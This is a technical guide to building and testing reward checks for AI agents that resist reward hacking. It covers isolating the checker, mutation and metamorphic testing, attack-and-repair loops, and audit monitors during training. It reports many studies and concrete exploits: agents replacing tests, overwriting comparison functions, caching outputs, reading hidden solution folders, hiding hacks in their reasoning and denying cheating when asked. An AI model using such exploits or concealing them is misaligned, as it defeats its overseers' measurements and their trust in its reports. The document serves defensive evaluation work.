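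A check that receives only the requested spreadsheet can't enforce the frame condition, which requires everything outside the task to stay unchanged, because it can't detect that the agent deleted another spreadsheet. If side effects matter, the builder can copy the whole disk or database from outside the agent's machine and inspect the copy without running any programs stored on it.

### Separating accounts

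When the check must share a machine with the agent's programs, separate operating-system accounts can limit what those programs read and change. In Multi-step SWE, submitted code runs under an account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs. The verifier ends the agent's processes before computing the reward. After the attack on the reward file, Zeng and colleagues also began sending the score through a channel that the agent can't write to.

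An agent may also try to stop the tests from running. Multi-step SWE therefore gives zero if the program fails to build, if a group of tests runs fewer cases than it should, or if grading takes too long. This is stricter than excluding failed checks from training, but it suits failures that the agent's own code can cause.

Accounts offer less protection when a task requires administrator rights, as some OSWorld tasks do, because an administrator can usually override the restrictions on other accounts. The protection also depends on the operating system and other shared software being secure. In the July 2026 incident, agents chained previously unknown vulnerabilities in a package service they had permission to use.

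### Hiding the expected answer

Denying the agent access to the expected answers stops it from copying them. In an early version of one Multi-step SWE task, a test program read the expected outputs from the verifier's files and passed 62 of 133 cases. Making the files readable only by the administrator account blocked this.

Moving a file may not be enough if the agent can find the answer elsewhere. In MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, BenchJack's patches removed the private answers from the agent's container. The exploit still succeeded on 74 of 75 competitions, the same number as before, because it could match the test items with public data that included the answers. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly reports that removing known leaks when training programming agents doesn't stop them from finding new ones, such as the original developers' solution, as they gather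 information.

Changing the inputs makes a leaked answer less useful. In one Multi-step SWE task, the agent has to speed up a cryptographic function. A test submission stored results and returned them when the same inputs repeated, which made the function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call. In an office task, the builder could change the names and amounts for each rollout, as long as the check computes the right answer from the new data.

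A builder can also plant decoy weaknesses, such as a hidden solution file, and use software to flag any agent that exploits them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) builds on this method. It gives reliable evidence of one kind of cheating but doesn't detect an agent that exploits a weakness nobody planted.

### Querying the running system

A settings file is easy to edit, and the program may not be using it. In one Multi-step SWE task, the agent upgrades a web application to newer versions of the Rails framework and must replace outdated features. A test submission passed that part of the check by turning off the warnings about those features in the configuration. The verifier now captures the warnings inside the running application. It also reads the Rails version from the running application, because a file that lists the version could be wrong.

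The same approach would improve the CUA-Gym task about file types in VS Code. The reward script reads an entry in the settings file, but another setting could override that entry. A check could instead open a .config file in the editor and read which language the editor has assigned to it, much as OSWorld's extension reports the editor's internal state.

But if the agent can modify the application, it may forge the application's answers too. Even an unmodified application can hide its mistakes, such as a payment date stored one day early. For important facts, a check can query the running application, then stop it and compare the answer with the stored data. Someone should investigate any mismatch, though it doesn't prove tampering.

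### The invoice check behind a boundary

For the invented invoice task, the builder puts the agent's browser, the accounts application and the check on three separate machines. A fourth machine runs a test mail server, which receives every email the application sends. The network lets the agent's machine connect only to the application's web pages.

| | Agent | Application | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
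| Application's screens | Uses them with an ordinary login | Provides them | Not needed |
| Database | No access | Reads and writes | Reads a copy |
| Test mail server | No access | Sends email to it | Reads the messages |
| Check's code and score | No access | No access | Full access |

There is no expected answer to hide, because the instruction gives the status, date and number of receipts, and the agent has to look up the customer anyway.

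The outbox row is only a record that the application sent a receipt. The mail server holds the message itself, so the check can confirm that it arrived:

```
delivered = mail_server.messages(received_during=attempt)
arrived   = len(delivered) == 1 and same_customer(delivered[0].recipient, customer)

reward = 1 if paid and dated and receipt and arrived and nothing_else else 0
```

The check waits for the application to finish its pending jobs before reading the messages, as it already does before copying the database. It treats all text in the messages and tables as data, including anything the agent typed into a form.

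An agent can no longer connect to the database from its own machine. If it gets in through a flaw in one of the application's forms and writes the status, the date and the outbox row, the reward is still 0 because the mail server has no message.

The agent could still write the status and date directly to the database and then send the receipt in the normal way. To detect this, the check can require change log entries for both fields. The application should send each entry to the grading machine as soon as the change is made, because an agent that can write to the database could later add false entries to a log stored there. The check would not detect an agent that took over the whole application and forged those messages too.

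The arrangement works because marking an invoice as paid doesn't require access to the database. If the task were to repair damaged records by hand, the agent would need that access, and the tables alone could no longer show how a row got there. The database server would have to log every command to a machine the agent can't reach.

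## Testing the check before training on it

The invoice check now covers the requested changes, side effects and delivery of the receipt, and the agent can't reach it. But its developer has tried it only on attempts that came to mind while writing it. A training run the size of CUA-Gym's would apply it to about two million attempts. Before training starts, the developer can test the check on attempts they already know to be right or wrong, then search for wrong attempts that nobody thought of.

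### The acceptance procedure

The procedure begins with the cheapest tests:

1. The reference solution passes.
2. An agent that does nothing fails.
3. An agent that claims success without acting fails.
4. The correct solution to a different task fails.
5. Attempts with planted faults fail.
6. Correct attempts that differ from the reference pass.
7. An adversary searches for wrong attempts that still pass.
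8. People review a random sample of attempts.

If the check gives a wrong verdict at any step, the developer fixes it and starts again from the first step, because a fix can break something that used to work.

The reference solution should run in the real environment, so that the developer tests the check on a state the application produces. Yin and colleagues describe two generated checks for a task to exchange an order. In one set-up, the model carried out the exchange, saved the resulting state and based its check on that state. This check accepted all nine correct cases and rejected all eight wrong ones. The other check had no usable expected state and rejected all nine correct cases.

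For the second step, the BenchJack researchers, Wang and colleagues, recommend running an agent that returns empty responses on every task and treating any score above zero as a flaw. It is also useful to run a lazy agent, which in the invoice task would set the status to "paid" and stop. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes an audit of 80 training environments generated from problems whose best answer is known in advance. The audit ran the best solution, an idle agent and an agent that took whatever looked best from the visible values, and all 80 environments passed.

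A false claim of success can't affect the invoice check, which ignores what the agent writes, but it can fool a model judge or a check that searches the agent's replies. The known-answer controls on τ-bench tested a reply-searching check for this weakness. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) pairs each false claim with a control. In one pair, both agents say at the end that they sent nothing outside the company, but only one is telling the truth, so a judge that reacts to the wording alone will get one of them wrong.

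In the fourth step, the developer does everything correctly but for invoice 1043 instead of 1042. A check for any newly paid invoice would pass this attempt. In Abrich's audit, AppWorld and WorkArena both rejected every such swap.

### From testing programs to testing checks

The fifth step comes from mutation testing, which programmers use to find out how good their tests are. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, by Jia and Harman, traces the idea to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. A tool makes many copies of a working program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as "or" in place of "and" in a condition. The tester runs the test suite on every mutant. If any test gives a different result than it gave on the original program, the suite has killed the mutant. Otherwise the mutant has survived, and the tester may need to add a test.

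Some mutants survive because the change makes no difference to what the program does. No test can kill these equivalent mutants, and no algorithm can find all of them, so people have to examine the survivors. The mutation score leaves them out:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

To test a state check, the developer plants the faults in the work being judged:

| Testing a program's tests | Testing a state check |
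|---|---|
| Original program | Reference solution |
| Mutant | Reference solution with one fault |
| Test suite | State check |
| Killed mutant | Faulty attempt that the check fails |
| Surviving mutant | Faulty attempt that the check passes |
| Equivalent mutant | Changed attempt whose result is still correct |

Editing the steps of the reference solution and rerunning them is usually better than editing the final state, because the application may respond to the fault. *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this for customer service tasks. Its program changes one step of a correct run, replays the run in a fresh environment and records the new responses. One edit removes the check of whether a customer is eligible for a refund. Another ends the run before the agent has done anything final. When an edit would break two rules at once, the program adjusts the other values so that only one is broken,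 and a fault the check misses can then be traced to that rule.

Mutation testing relies on two assumptions that may not hold here. The first is that programmers are competent, so real faults are small departures from a correct program. An agent early in training is often far from a correct solution, and an exploit may not resemble one at all. The second is that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will also catch most combinations of them. Jia and Harman report experiments on small programs in which tests that killed all the single-change mutants also killed over 99% of those with two or three changes. In a state check, however, two faults can cancel out. For example, a check that compares totals can miss an extra payment request if another was deleted.

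### Planting faults in the invoice task

Suppose the accounts application lets the user edit the payment date that appears on a receipt before sending it. The developer makes 11 changes to the reference solution, one at a time:

| Change to the reference solution | Verdict | Conditions that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the receipt | Fail | receipt, arrived |
| Leaves today's date on the invoice | Fail | dated |
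| Enters 3 March of last year | Fail | dated |
| Sends the receipt to the customer of invoice 1041 | Fail | receipt, arrived |
| Sends the receipt twice | Fail | receipt, arrived |
| Also marks invoice 1041 as paid | Fail | nothing_else |
| Also changes the amount on invoice 1042 | Fail | nothing_else |
| Writes a receipt row into the outbox but sends no email | Fail | arrived |
| Sends a receipt that gives the payment date as 13 March | Pass | none |
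| Writes the status and date directly into the database, then sends the receipt normally | Pass | none |
| Saves the finished invoice a second time | Pass | none |

Saving the invoice twice leaves the books and the email correct, so this change is equivalent to the reference. The check caught eight of the other ten changes, for a mutation score of 80%.

The two cases that still pass the check need different fixes. The check ignored the receipt's wording because the user hadn't specified any, but the payment date still has to be correct, and the developer can have the check read it from the delivered email. The direct write will keep passing until the developer adds the test for matching change log entries.

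The developer can also look for gaps in the list of faults by deleting one condition of the check at a time. If they delete *paid*, the score stays at 80%, because every fault on the list leaves invoice 1042 marked as paid. The list therefore also needs an attempt in which the agent enters the date and sends the receipt but leaves the invoice open.

The program that plants the faults needs testing too. In one test by Kadu and colleagues, a formatting error prevented the program from creating the corrupted record. Their system returned "monitor error" instead of counting the corruption as caught. A developer should confirm that each fault is present in the final state before recording the verdict, as Abrich did.

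### What planted faults have found

Scale AI's corruption of 38 documents was a mutation test with a single kind of fault. Two larger tests used many kinds.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tested the checks for 40 scientific computing tasks, which ask for outputs such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan made 780 wrong versions of the reference outputs by scaling them, adding noise, shuffling rows and so on, then ran each through the task's real check. Five checks were too loose. One tested only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the best results had become "not a number".

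Rajan had also told models to attack the same tasks, and they exploited none of these five faults. Attackers look for shortcuts, while planting faults also reveals loose tolerances and fields that the check never reads.

Rajan could repair four of the five checks. The fifth accepted a map whose values were too large by a factor of 1.34, and someone who knows the field has to decide how much error the method allows. Until then, nobody can say whether the check missed a real fault or accepted an equivalent mutant, meaning an altered output that is still correct within the allowed error.

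The other test concerns computer-use tasks that span several applications. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) reports that many of the automatically generated checks tested only whether the agent's results agreed with each other. Of 135 final checks, 76 used only values computed during the run. Such a check might compare the total in a spreadsheet with the total in an email, and would pass if the same wrong figure appeared in both.

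To fix this, the researchers replaced the values a check depends on with values from a known correct run. They then changed values at different points in the workflow. Checks on later steps caught 4,711 of the changes, and the final checks caught 823. Comparing the outcome with the correct one caught 6,394, more than all the checks together. Another 5,929 changes went undetected, though some may have been harmless, since not every intermediate value affects the result.

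### What a clean result proves

Suppose a check makes no mistakes in *n* trials. If its true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, 300 clean trials let the developer be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%. With ten clean trials, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, and the exact bound is 26%. Even after 1,000 clean trials, the miss rate could be 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false passes in a training run with a million wrong attempts.

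The rule requires a random sample of the attempts that the check will face, but the developer chose the ten faults in the invoice task. If the repaired check catches all ten, that doesn't show that its miss rate is below 26%. A developer who forgot to check the date on the receipt would probably also forget to plant a receipt with the wrong date. Near-copies of the same fault make the problem worse, since they increase *n* without testing anything new.

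A second person who hasn't seen the check or the first list of faults can write another list. Kadu and colleagues chose a second set of corruptions before running it, but they had already read the file, so they don't treat the results as blind evidence.

A random sample of the agent's own attempts supports the rule, but only for the agent as it is now. Training changes which wrong attempts are common, favouring those that pass the check.

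### Changes that should or shouldn't affect the verdict

Sometimes the developer doesn't know whether an attempt is correct but does know how a change should affect the check's verdict. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation, an idea that goes back to a 1998 report by Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits can still test a sine program by checking that it gives the same result for π − 1.234.

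For the invoice check, useful relations include these:

- If the customer has a different name in both the starting data and the final state, the verdict stays the same.
- If the starting data contains an extra invoice that the agent never touches, the verdict stays the same.
- If the agent also changes an unrelated invoice, a pass becomes a fail and a fail stays a fail.
- If the agent reopens invoice 1042 at the end, a pass becomes a fail.

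The developer can apply these relations to hundreds of recorded attempts without labelling them first. The developer needs both kinds, because a check that passes every attempt satisfies the first two relations.

Froger and colleagues tested Gaia2's verifier in a similar way. They took the known correct actions for each task, changed them in ways they knew would either keep them correct or make them incorrect, and compared the verifier's verdicts with the expected ones. Under the verifier's rules, for example, an agent may do two independent actions in either order, but it must reply to the right email.

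Froger and colleagues point out that these tests catch only behaviour that someone anticipated, and that an altered reference run may not look like anything a real agent would do. For example, probably no one would have thought to plant a message full of template code before an agent in training produced one. They therefore also tested the verifier on the 450 hand-labelled attempts by real agents. It accepted 95% of the correct attempts, and 89% when they replaced the language model inside it with Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7.

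Some of the verifier's false negatives are predictable. If the reference solution sends a message through the Chats app, an agent that sends the same message through the Messages app fails. The verifier is designed for instructions that leave no such choice, so task authors have to write them that way.

The developer should test the invoice check on at least three correct attempts: one that sends the receipt first, one that corrects a mistyped invoice date before sending the receipt, and one that uses the "mark as paid" button on the list with only invoice 1042 ticked. The new condition on the receipt's date needs its own cases, such as a receipt with the date written as 3/3 or with no date.

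### Setting an adversary on the check

In the seventh step, a model tries to earn the reward without doing the task. The result depends a lot on which model is used. On 49 programming tasks, Rajan found that Claude Sonnet 4 could pass 22.4% of them with a patch that behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 57.8%. Both models had seen part of the correct fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0%.

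A successful attack also needs checking, because the attacker may have solved the task. When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the correct fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. A patch that behaves differently from the correct fix may also be a valid solution, so Rajan's rates probably include some false alarms.

Repairs are even easier to misjudge. A model wrote new tests to block the exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result failed on the correct fix. In the run that didn't filter out such tests, a model judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired. When Rajan ran the new tests on the correct fixes and the exploits, only one repair worked.

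### Repeated attack and repair

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated the cycle of attack and repair. (This is a different group from the one that built Multi-step SWE.) They wanted to know whether a weaker model could make checks safer against stronger ones. For the main experiment, they used GPT-5.6 Luna on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench:

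1. **Separation.** The system runs the reference solution in a disposable container and records which files it changes. From then on, it copies only files on that list to a separate container, where the check runs.
2. **Attack.** Luna reads the check's code and tries up to three times to earn full reward without doing the task. A model judge confirms that a successful attempt really was an exploit.
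3. **Repair.** Luna studies the exploit and proposes a change to the check, the agent's environment or the list of copied files.
4. **Validation.** If the repair passes three safeguards, it becomes the target of the next attack. Otherwise Luna tries again.

The safeguards protect honest solutions. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken the check or change what the task requires. The system then replays known correct solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a model must solve the task without having seen the reference solution or the check.

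The loop ran for up to 15 rounds. Zeng and colleagues then told stronger models to attack the results, with three attempts per task:

| Share of attempts that succeeded | Original | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by Claude Opus 5, check hidden | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack by GPT-5.6 Sol, check hidden | 43.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% |
| Attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro, check hidden | 23.2% | 19.9% | 8.2% |
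| Attack by Claude Opus 5, check visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Attack by GPT-5.6 Sol, check visible | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% |
| Attack by Gemini 3.1 Pro, check visible | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% |
| Honest work by Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation worked best against published exploits. When Opus 5 received a list of them but not the check's code, its success rate fell from 95.4% to 18.3% after separation and to 5.2% after the loop. Separation did little against attackers who could read the code. Even after the loop, Opus 5 with access to the code succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, and at least once on 71.6% of the tasks.

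Repeated attacks helped because they found a different exploit after each one was repaired. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in an astronomy library. Luna first passed by replacing the tests. When the repaired check used its own tests, Luna disabled the function that compared the numbers. The next version had its own comparison function, which Luna overwrote while the program was running. Later attacks involved making up answers for the test cases, skipping tests and ending the program early. All three of Opus 5's attacks on the final version failed. A single repair based on up to 15 attacks collected in advance left the comparison function exposed, and all three attacks on that version succeeded.

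The gains slowed as the loop went on. With the check visible, Opus 5's success rate fell from 96.1% to 76.8% in the first two rounds, but only to 63.1% over the next 13.

Without the three safeguards, the loop reduced that rate further, to 57.5%. But Opus 5's success at honest work fell from 91.2% to 71.2%, so some of the extra security came from rejecting good solutions. Replaying known solutions did the most to preserve success at honest work, but the fresh attempt caught mistakes that replay missed. For example, when the task was to build an image classifier, one repair left a file off the copying list. All 11 known solutions still passed because none of them needed the file, but the fresh attempt did.

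The recorded model costs averaged $1.45 per task, more than three times what CUA-Gym spent to generate and verify a task. That is cheap enough for a training set of a few thousand tasks.

None of the experiments used a graphical interface. Besides Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues tested another set of terminal tasks and a set of GPU programs, and Opus 5 still succeeded in 74.2% and 81.1% of its attacks, respectively, when it could see the check. Many of the exploits worked because the check had to run the agent's code. The invoice check only reads data, so those exploits wouldn't work there. But a desktop or web task has more state to protect, and nobody has shown that the loop would find the gaps in a frame condition.

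The attack rates don't predict what would happen in training either. An ordinary agent isn't told to cheat and usually can't read the check, but it gets many more attempts. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the repaired tasks. They used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, so it also judged its own attacks.

### What "patched" means

BenchJack's repair loop works in much the same way. BenchJack builds an exploit, a coding agent patches the benchmark, and BenchJack attacks the new version. The loop stops when BenchJack can't produce a working exploit or when only a redesign would help. Wang and colleagues ran it for three rounds on the four benchmarks that had held up best after one round of patching. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10%, and on OSWorld and WebArena it reached zero.

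They describe those two benchmarks as fully patched, but they showed only that BenchJack stopped finding exploits. Claude Code ran both the attacks and the repairs, so a weakness that it tends to overlook could survive every round. Rajan's results show how much a stronger attacker can find. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, Opus 5 broke many checks that Luna had repaired for up to 15 rounds.

A few failed attacks are also weak evidence that a check is hard to exploit. Zeng and colleagues' loop could stop after three failures in a row, but an attacker that succeeds 63% of the time would still fail three times in a row in about one case in twenty.

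A developer learns even less from testing a patch against the exploit that prompted it. After one round of patching, almost all of BenchJack's original exploits had stopped working. But when BenchJack attacked again, it found new ones, and the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks.

A low attack rate can also hide false negatives, since a check that rejected everything would count as fully patched by that measure. As Wang and colleagues describe it, BenchJack's loop has no step that replays honest solutions. Such a step could have exposed the OSWorld patch that also penalised honest agents.

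A developer who repairs a check this way should therefore reserve one attacker for the final test, preferably a stronger model from another company. The developer should then report which attacker was used, how many attempts it had, whether it could read the check, and what share of honest solutions still pass.

### Reviewing a sample by hand

Models do much of the judging in the earlier steps, and their verdicts differ on hard cases. Rajan used two models to review 169 accepted patches that behaved differently from the correct fix. One marked 60 of them wrong. The other marked 56 of those and another 32 wrong, and no person labelled any of the patches.

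In a separate audit of terminal tasks, Zeng and colleagues had human reviewers check the first 49 environments in which a model judge had confirmed an exploit. The reviewers found no mistakes by the judge. If these environments had been a random sample, the rule of three would put the judge's error rate below about 6%, but the first 49 may differ from the rest.

Before training, the developer can run several models on the invoice task and others like it, then draw 60 passing attempts at random. If reviewers find that all 60 are correct, probably fewer than 5% of all passes are false. They should also review a sample of the fails for correct work that the check rejected. Reviewers should see the instruction, the recording and the final state before they see the verdict, since annotators in the Universal Verifier study often changed their grades after reading the verifier's reasons.

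When reviewers find an attempt that the check wrongly passed, the developer adds it to the list of planted faults. If the check wrongly rejected an attempt, the developer adds it to the list of valid alternatives. The check runs automatically on both lists whenever someone changes the check or the application.

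## Watching a training run for reward without real success

A check that passes every test before training can still fail later. An improving agent reaches screens and states it never reached before, and some of these may satisfy the check without satisfying the request. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a repeating pattern in which a check guides the agent well until the agent outgrows it, and somebody then has to improve the check before its rewards are useful again.

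Suppose the accounts application in the invented invoice task has a "quick receipt" button. The button takes an invoice number and a payment date and emails a receipt, but leaves the amount paid at zero. The invoice check reads the date on the delivered receipt but not the amount. Nobody tested the check with a wrong amount, because the ordinary receipt page fills in the amount automatically. An untrained agent may never find the button, but a better one may discover that it saves a dozen clicks.

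### An audit check that never affects the reward

The most direct way to notice such a shortcut is to grade some of the attempts with a second check, an audit check, that does not affect the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the audit score stays flat or falls, the agent is probably learning to satisfy only the reward check.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model for 500 steps on 1,461 hard programming problems. The reward came mainly from a standard test program that the submitted code could interfere with. A stricter program, used only for auditing, ran the same tests in isolation. When the prompt described ways to defeat the standard program, the standard pass rate rose in all four models while the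 strict pass rate stayed near zero. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't prevent it. A gap between the two rates also appeared when the prompt never mentioned cheating and the models had only been trained earlier on text about the testing software.

The Qwen models sometimes passed the strict program, but mostly by writing the expected answers into their code. Both programs used the same test cases, so neither could detect this. An audit check should therefore use different evidence from the reward check, and preferably have a different author. For the invoice task, the audit check could compare every line of the delivered receipt with the invoice.

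A disagreement between the checks doesn't prove reward hacking, since the audit check is sometimes wrong too. Hu and colleagues counted an attempt as a confirmed hack only if it passed the standard program, failed the strict one, and contained a known method of cheating. That rule avoids false positives but misses new methods, so people still need to read some of the unexplained disagreements.

An audit check can be slow and use a lot of compute because it runs on only a sample of attempts. In a full CUA-Gym run, using the Universal Verifier to judge 400 attempts every 50 updates would take about 520,000 model calls, compared with 130 million to judge every attempt.

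The developer should keep a good audit check out of the reward, because the agent would otherwise learn to satisfy both checks, and their agreement would no longer be good evidence of real success. Repeatedly choosing the checkpoint with the best audit score has the same effect, but weaker.

### Other warning signs

A sudden drop in the length of attempts can mean that the agent has found a way to earn reward without doing the task, though the drop in the CUA-Gym runs was harmless. An increase in length can also be a warning. When the Qwen team rewarded web pages using a judge that was given only code and screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code to raise its score. Using a judge that was given recordings of the page in use kept the length stable and led to higher test scores.

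Another sign is an odd action that spreads through the rewarded attempts, like the template code in Gaia2's messages. The developer can count how often each button, command and web address appears in passing attempts and compare the counts with those from earlier in the run. An action that suddenly becomes common across unrelated tasks is worth checking, even if each attempt seems reasonable on its own.

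The developer can also include a few impossible tasks, such as sending a receipt for an invoice that doesn't exist. If the agent passes one, the check or the task is faulty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* reports that four recent models cheated on 78 to 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions. The developer should never train the agent on impossible tasks, because only an undeserved pass can earn a reward on them. OSWorld's infeasible tasks are different because an agent can earn the reward honestly by reporting the problem.

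The agent's own account of its work is a weaker signal. In the runs by Hu and colleagues where the prompt never mentioned cheating, the written reasoning omitted or disguised about 30% of the two Qwen models' confirmed hacks and nearly all of Llama's and Gemma's. Nothing in the reward encouraged this concealment. Asking the agent afterward may not help either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all of them cheating, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

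### An invented training run

Suppose a developer trains an agent on many versions of the invoice task, with different customers, amounts and dates. Every 100 updates, the audit check grades 400 attempts. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Update | Earned the reward | Earned the reward and passed the audit | Earned the reward but failed the audit | Average number of actions | Used "quick receipt" |
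|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 28% | 2% | 24 | 0% |
| 200 | 45% | 42% | 3% | 23 | 1% |
| 300 | 58% | 44% | 14% | 21 | 12% |
| 400 | 74% | 38% | 36% | 17 | 34% |
| 500 | 88% | 21% | 67% | 13 | 65% |

The reward rises at every measurement. But the share of attempts that do the whole job peaks at 44% and then falls by half.

In the first two measurements, an average of 10 in 400 attempts (2.5%) earned the reward but failed the audit, which gives a baseline for normal disagreement. If attempts were independent, that count would have a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.025 × 0.975) ≈ 3.1, so a count above 20 would be very unlikely by chance. At update 300 the count is 56. Attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other, so the developer should either draw each attempt from a different task or set a higher threshold.

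At that point the average attempt is only two actions shorter than before, which wouldn't alarm anyone. But use of "quick receipt" has risen from 1% to 12%, so the developer knows where to look.

### Suspicious behaviour and reward in coding tasks

The Qwen team measured which suspicious behaviours went with passing the tests when one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, worked on programming tasks. The researchers had already hardened the tasks by removing later changes from each project's history, which could reveal the solution, and by cutting off the network where the task didn't need it. An automated reviewer then looked for seven behaviours in the recorded attempts:

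| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tailoring the code to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Retrieving the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
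| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |

The first five behaviours exploit weaknesses in the environment, and attempts that used them passed less often than average. The researchers take this as a sign that hardening had removed much of the benefit. Attempts that retrieved a solution passed 12 points more often than average, even though the obvious leaks were gone.

These figures come from the hardened tasks, so they don't show how much the hardening changed. They also don't account for task difficulty. Agents may turn to shortcuts when they are stuck, so a shortcut that works on hard tasks could still have a below-average pass rate. To find out what training will reinforce, a developer should compare attempts at the same task, because the training algorithm makes that same comparison.

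The researchers then added a behaviour monitor to the training. It checks a log of the agent's commands, network connections and file edits against a list of known patterns, and penalises the parts of an attempt that match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects recent attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. When it finds a new shortcut that recurs, the researchers add it to the list.

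| Average over three versions of SWE-bench | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without triggering it | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The last two rows add up to the ordinary pass rate, which was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. A developer who looked only at passes would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, which cheated more. During the unmonitored run, the pass rate could keep rising even as the share of clean passes fell sharply near the end.

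The same monitor was used to shape the training and to identify clean passes, so if the agent had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, passes that used it would have been counted as clean. An audit by people or by an unrelated monitor would give a better estimate of how much cheating remained.

### Planting shortcuts that software can detect

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid the problem of judging an agent's intentions by planting the shortcuts themselves. They put a wrapper around 21 text games, such as Wordle and Battleship, that gives the agent a small simulated file system. Some of the files contain a shortcut:

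- the solution to a puzzle;
- the game's source code, with a bug that the player can exploit;
- the instructions given to the opponent;
- a file whose text goes into the opponent's instructions.

Every action passes through the wrapper, which records whether the agent used the shortcut. Across 12 models, the average hack rate was 17.2%, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's hack rate with one shortcut did not reliably predict its rate with another. For example, GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of its trials and altered them in 5.7%.

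Most models cheated more as the games became harder. Instructions to follow the rules reduced cheating, and an explicit ban reduced it further, but no instruction stopped it entirely. Threatening to replace the model if it lost made little difference. When a model played a series of ten Wordle games and could remember the earlier ones, it almost always cheated again after cheating once.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* applies the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each task has an extra folder named "admin", which contains the reference solution and the tests, and software logs every access to those files. A note in the folder explains what the files are for. The researchers ran five models with no added instruction and with four increasingly specific ones:

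| Model | No instruction | Avoid any hacking vulnerability | Avoid any information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

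When the prompt didn't warn against shortcuts, it is debatable whether reading the folder was cheating, since the note didn't forbid it. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to redo the work without it. Reading the folder was more clearly cheating when the prompt did warn against shortcuts. The vaguest warning is the most realistic, because a developer who knew about a particular gap would close it. That warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models but raised it for Gemini. Even a precise ban left room for argument, as GLM-5.2 noted that the rule forbade reading the files but questioned whether running them was allowed.

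*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a similar effect when it tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% overall but increased it in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure, so a monitor that watched only for web searches would have overstated the improvement.

The rates in the Terminal-Bench version are lower bounds because the software detects only the planted shortcuts. Half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of an attempt, so a developer could sometimes detect the problem before the agent had done much work.

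These experiments tested finished models, but a developer could also use planted shortcuts to test a model during training. For the invoice task, the developer might leave a link in the application to a page of "test receipts" that the agent has no reason to open. The developer should run these tasks as periodic tests whose results don't affect the agent's training. Otherwise, if the shortcut helps the agent pass, training will reinforce the behaviour that the developer wanted to measure.

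### How often current models cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched on 1 December 2026, compares 20 models. It measures how often each one cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Both sources give results for individual models:

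| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
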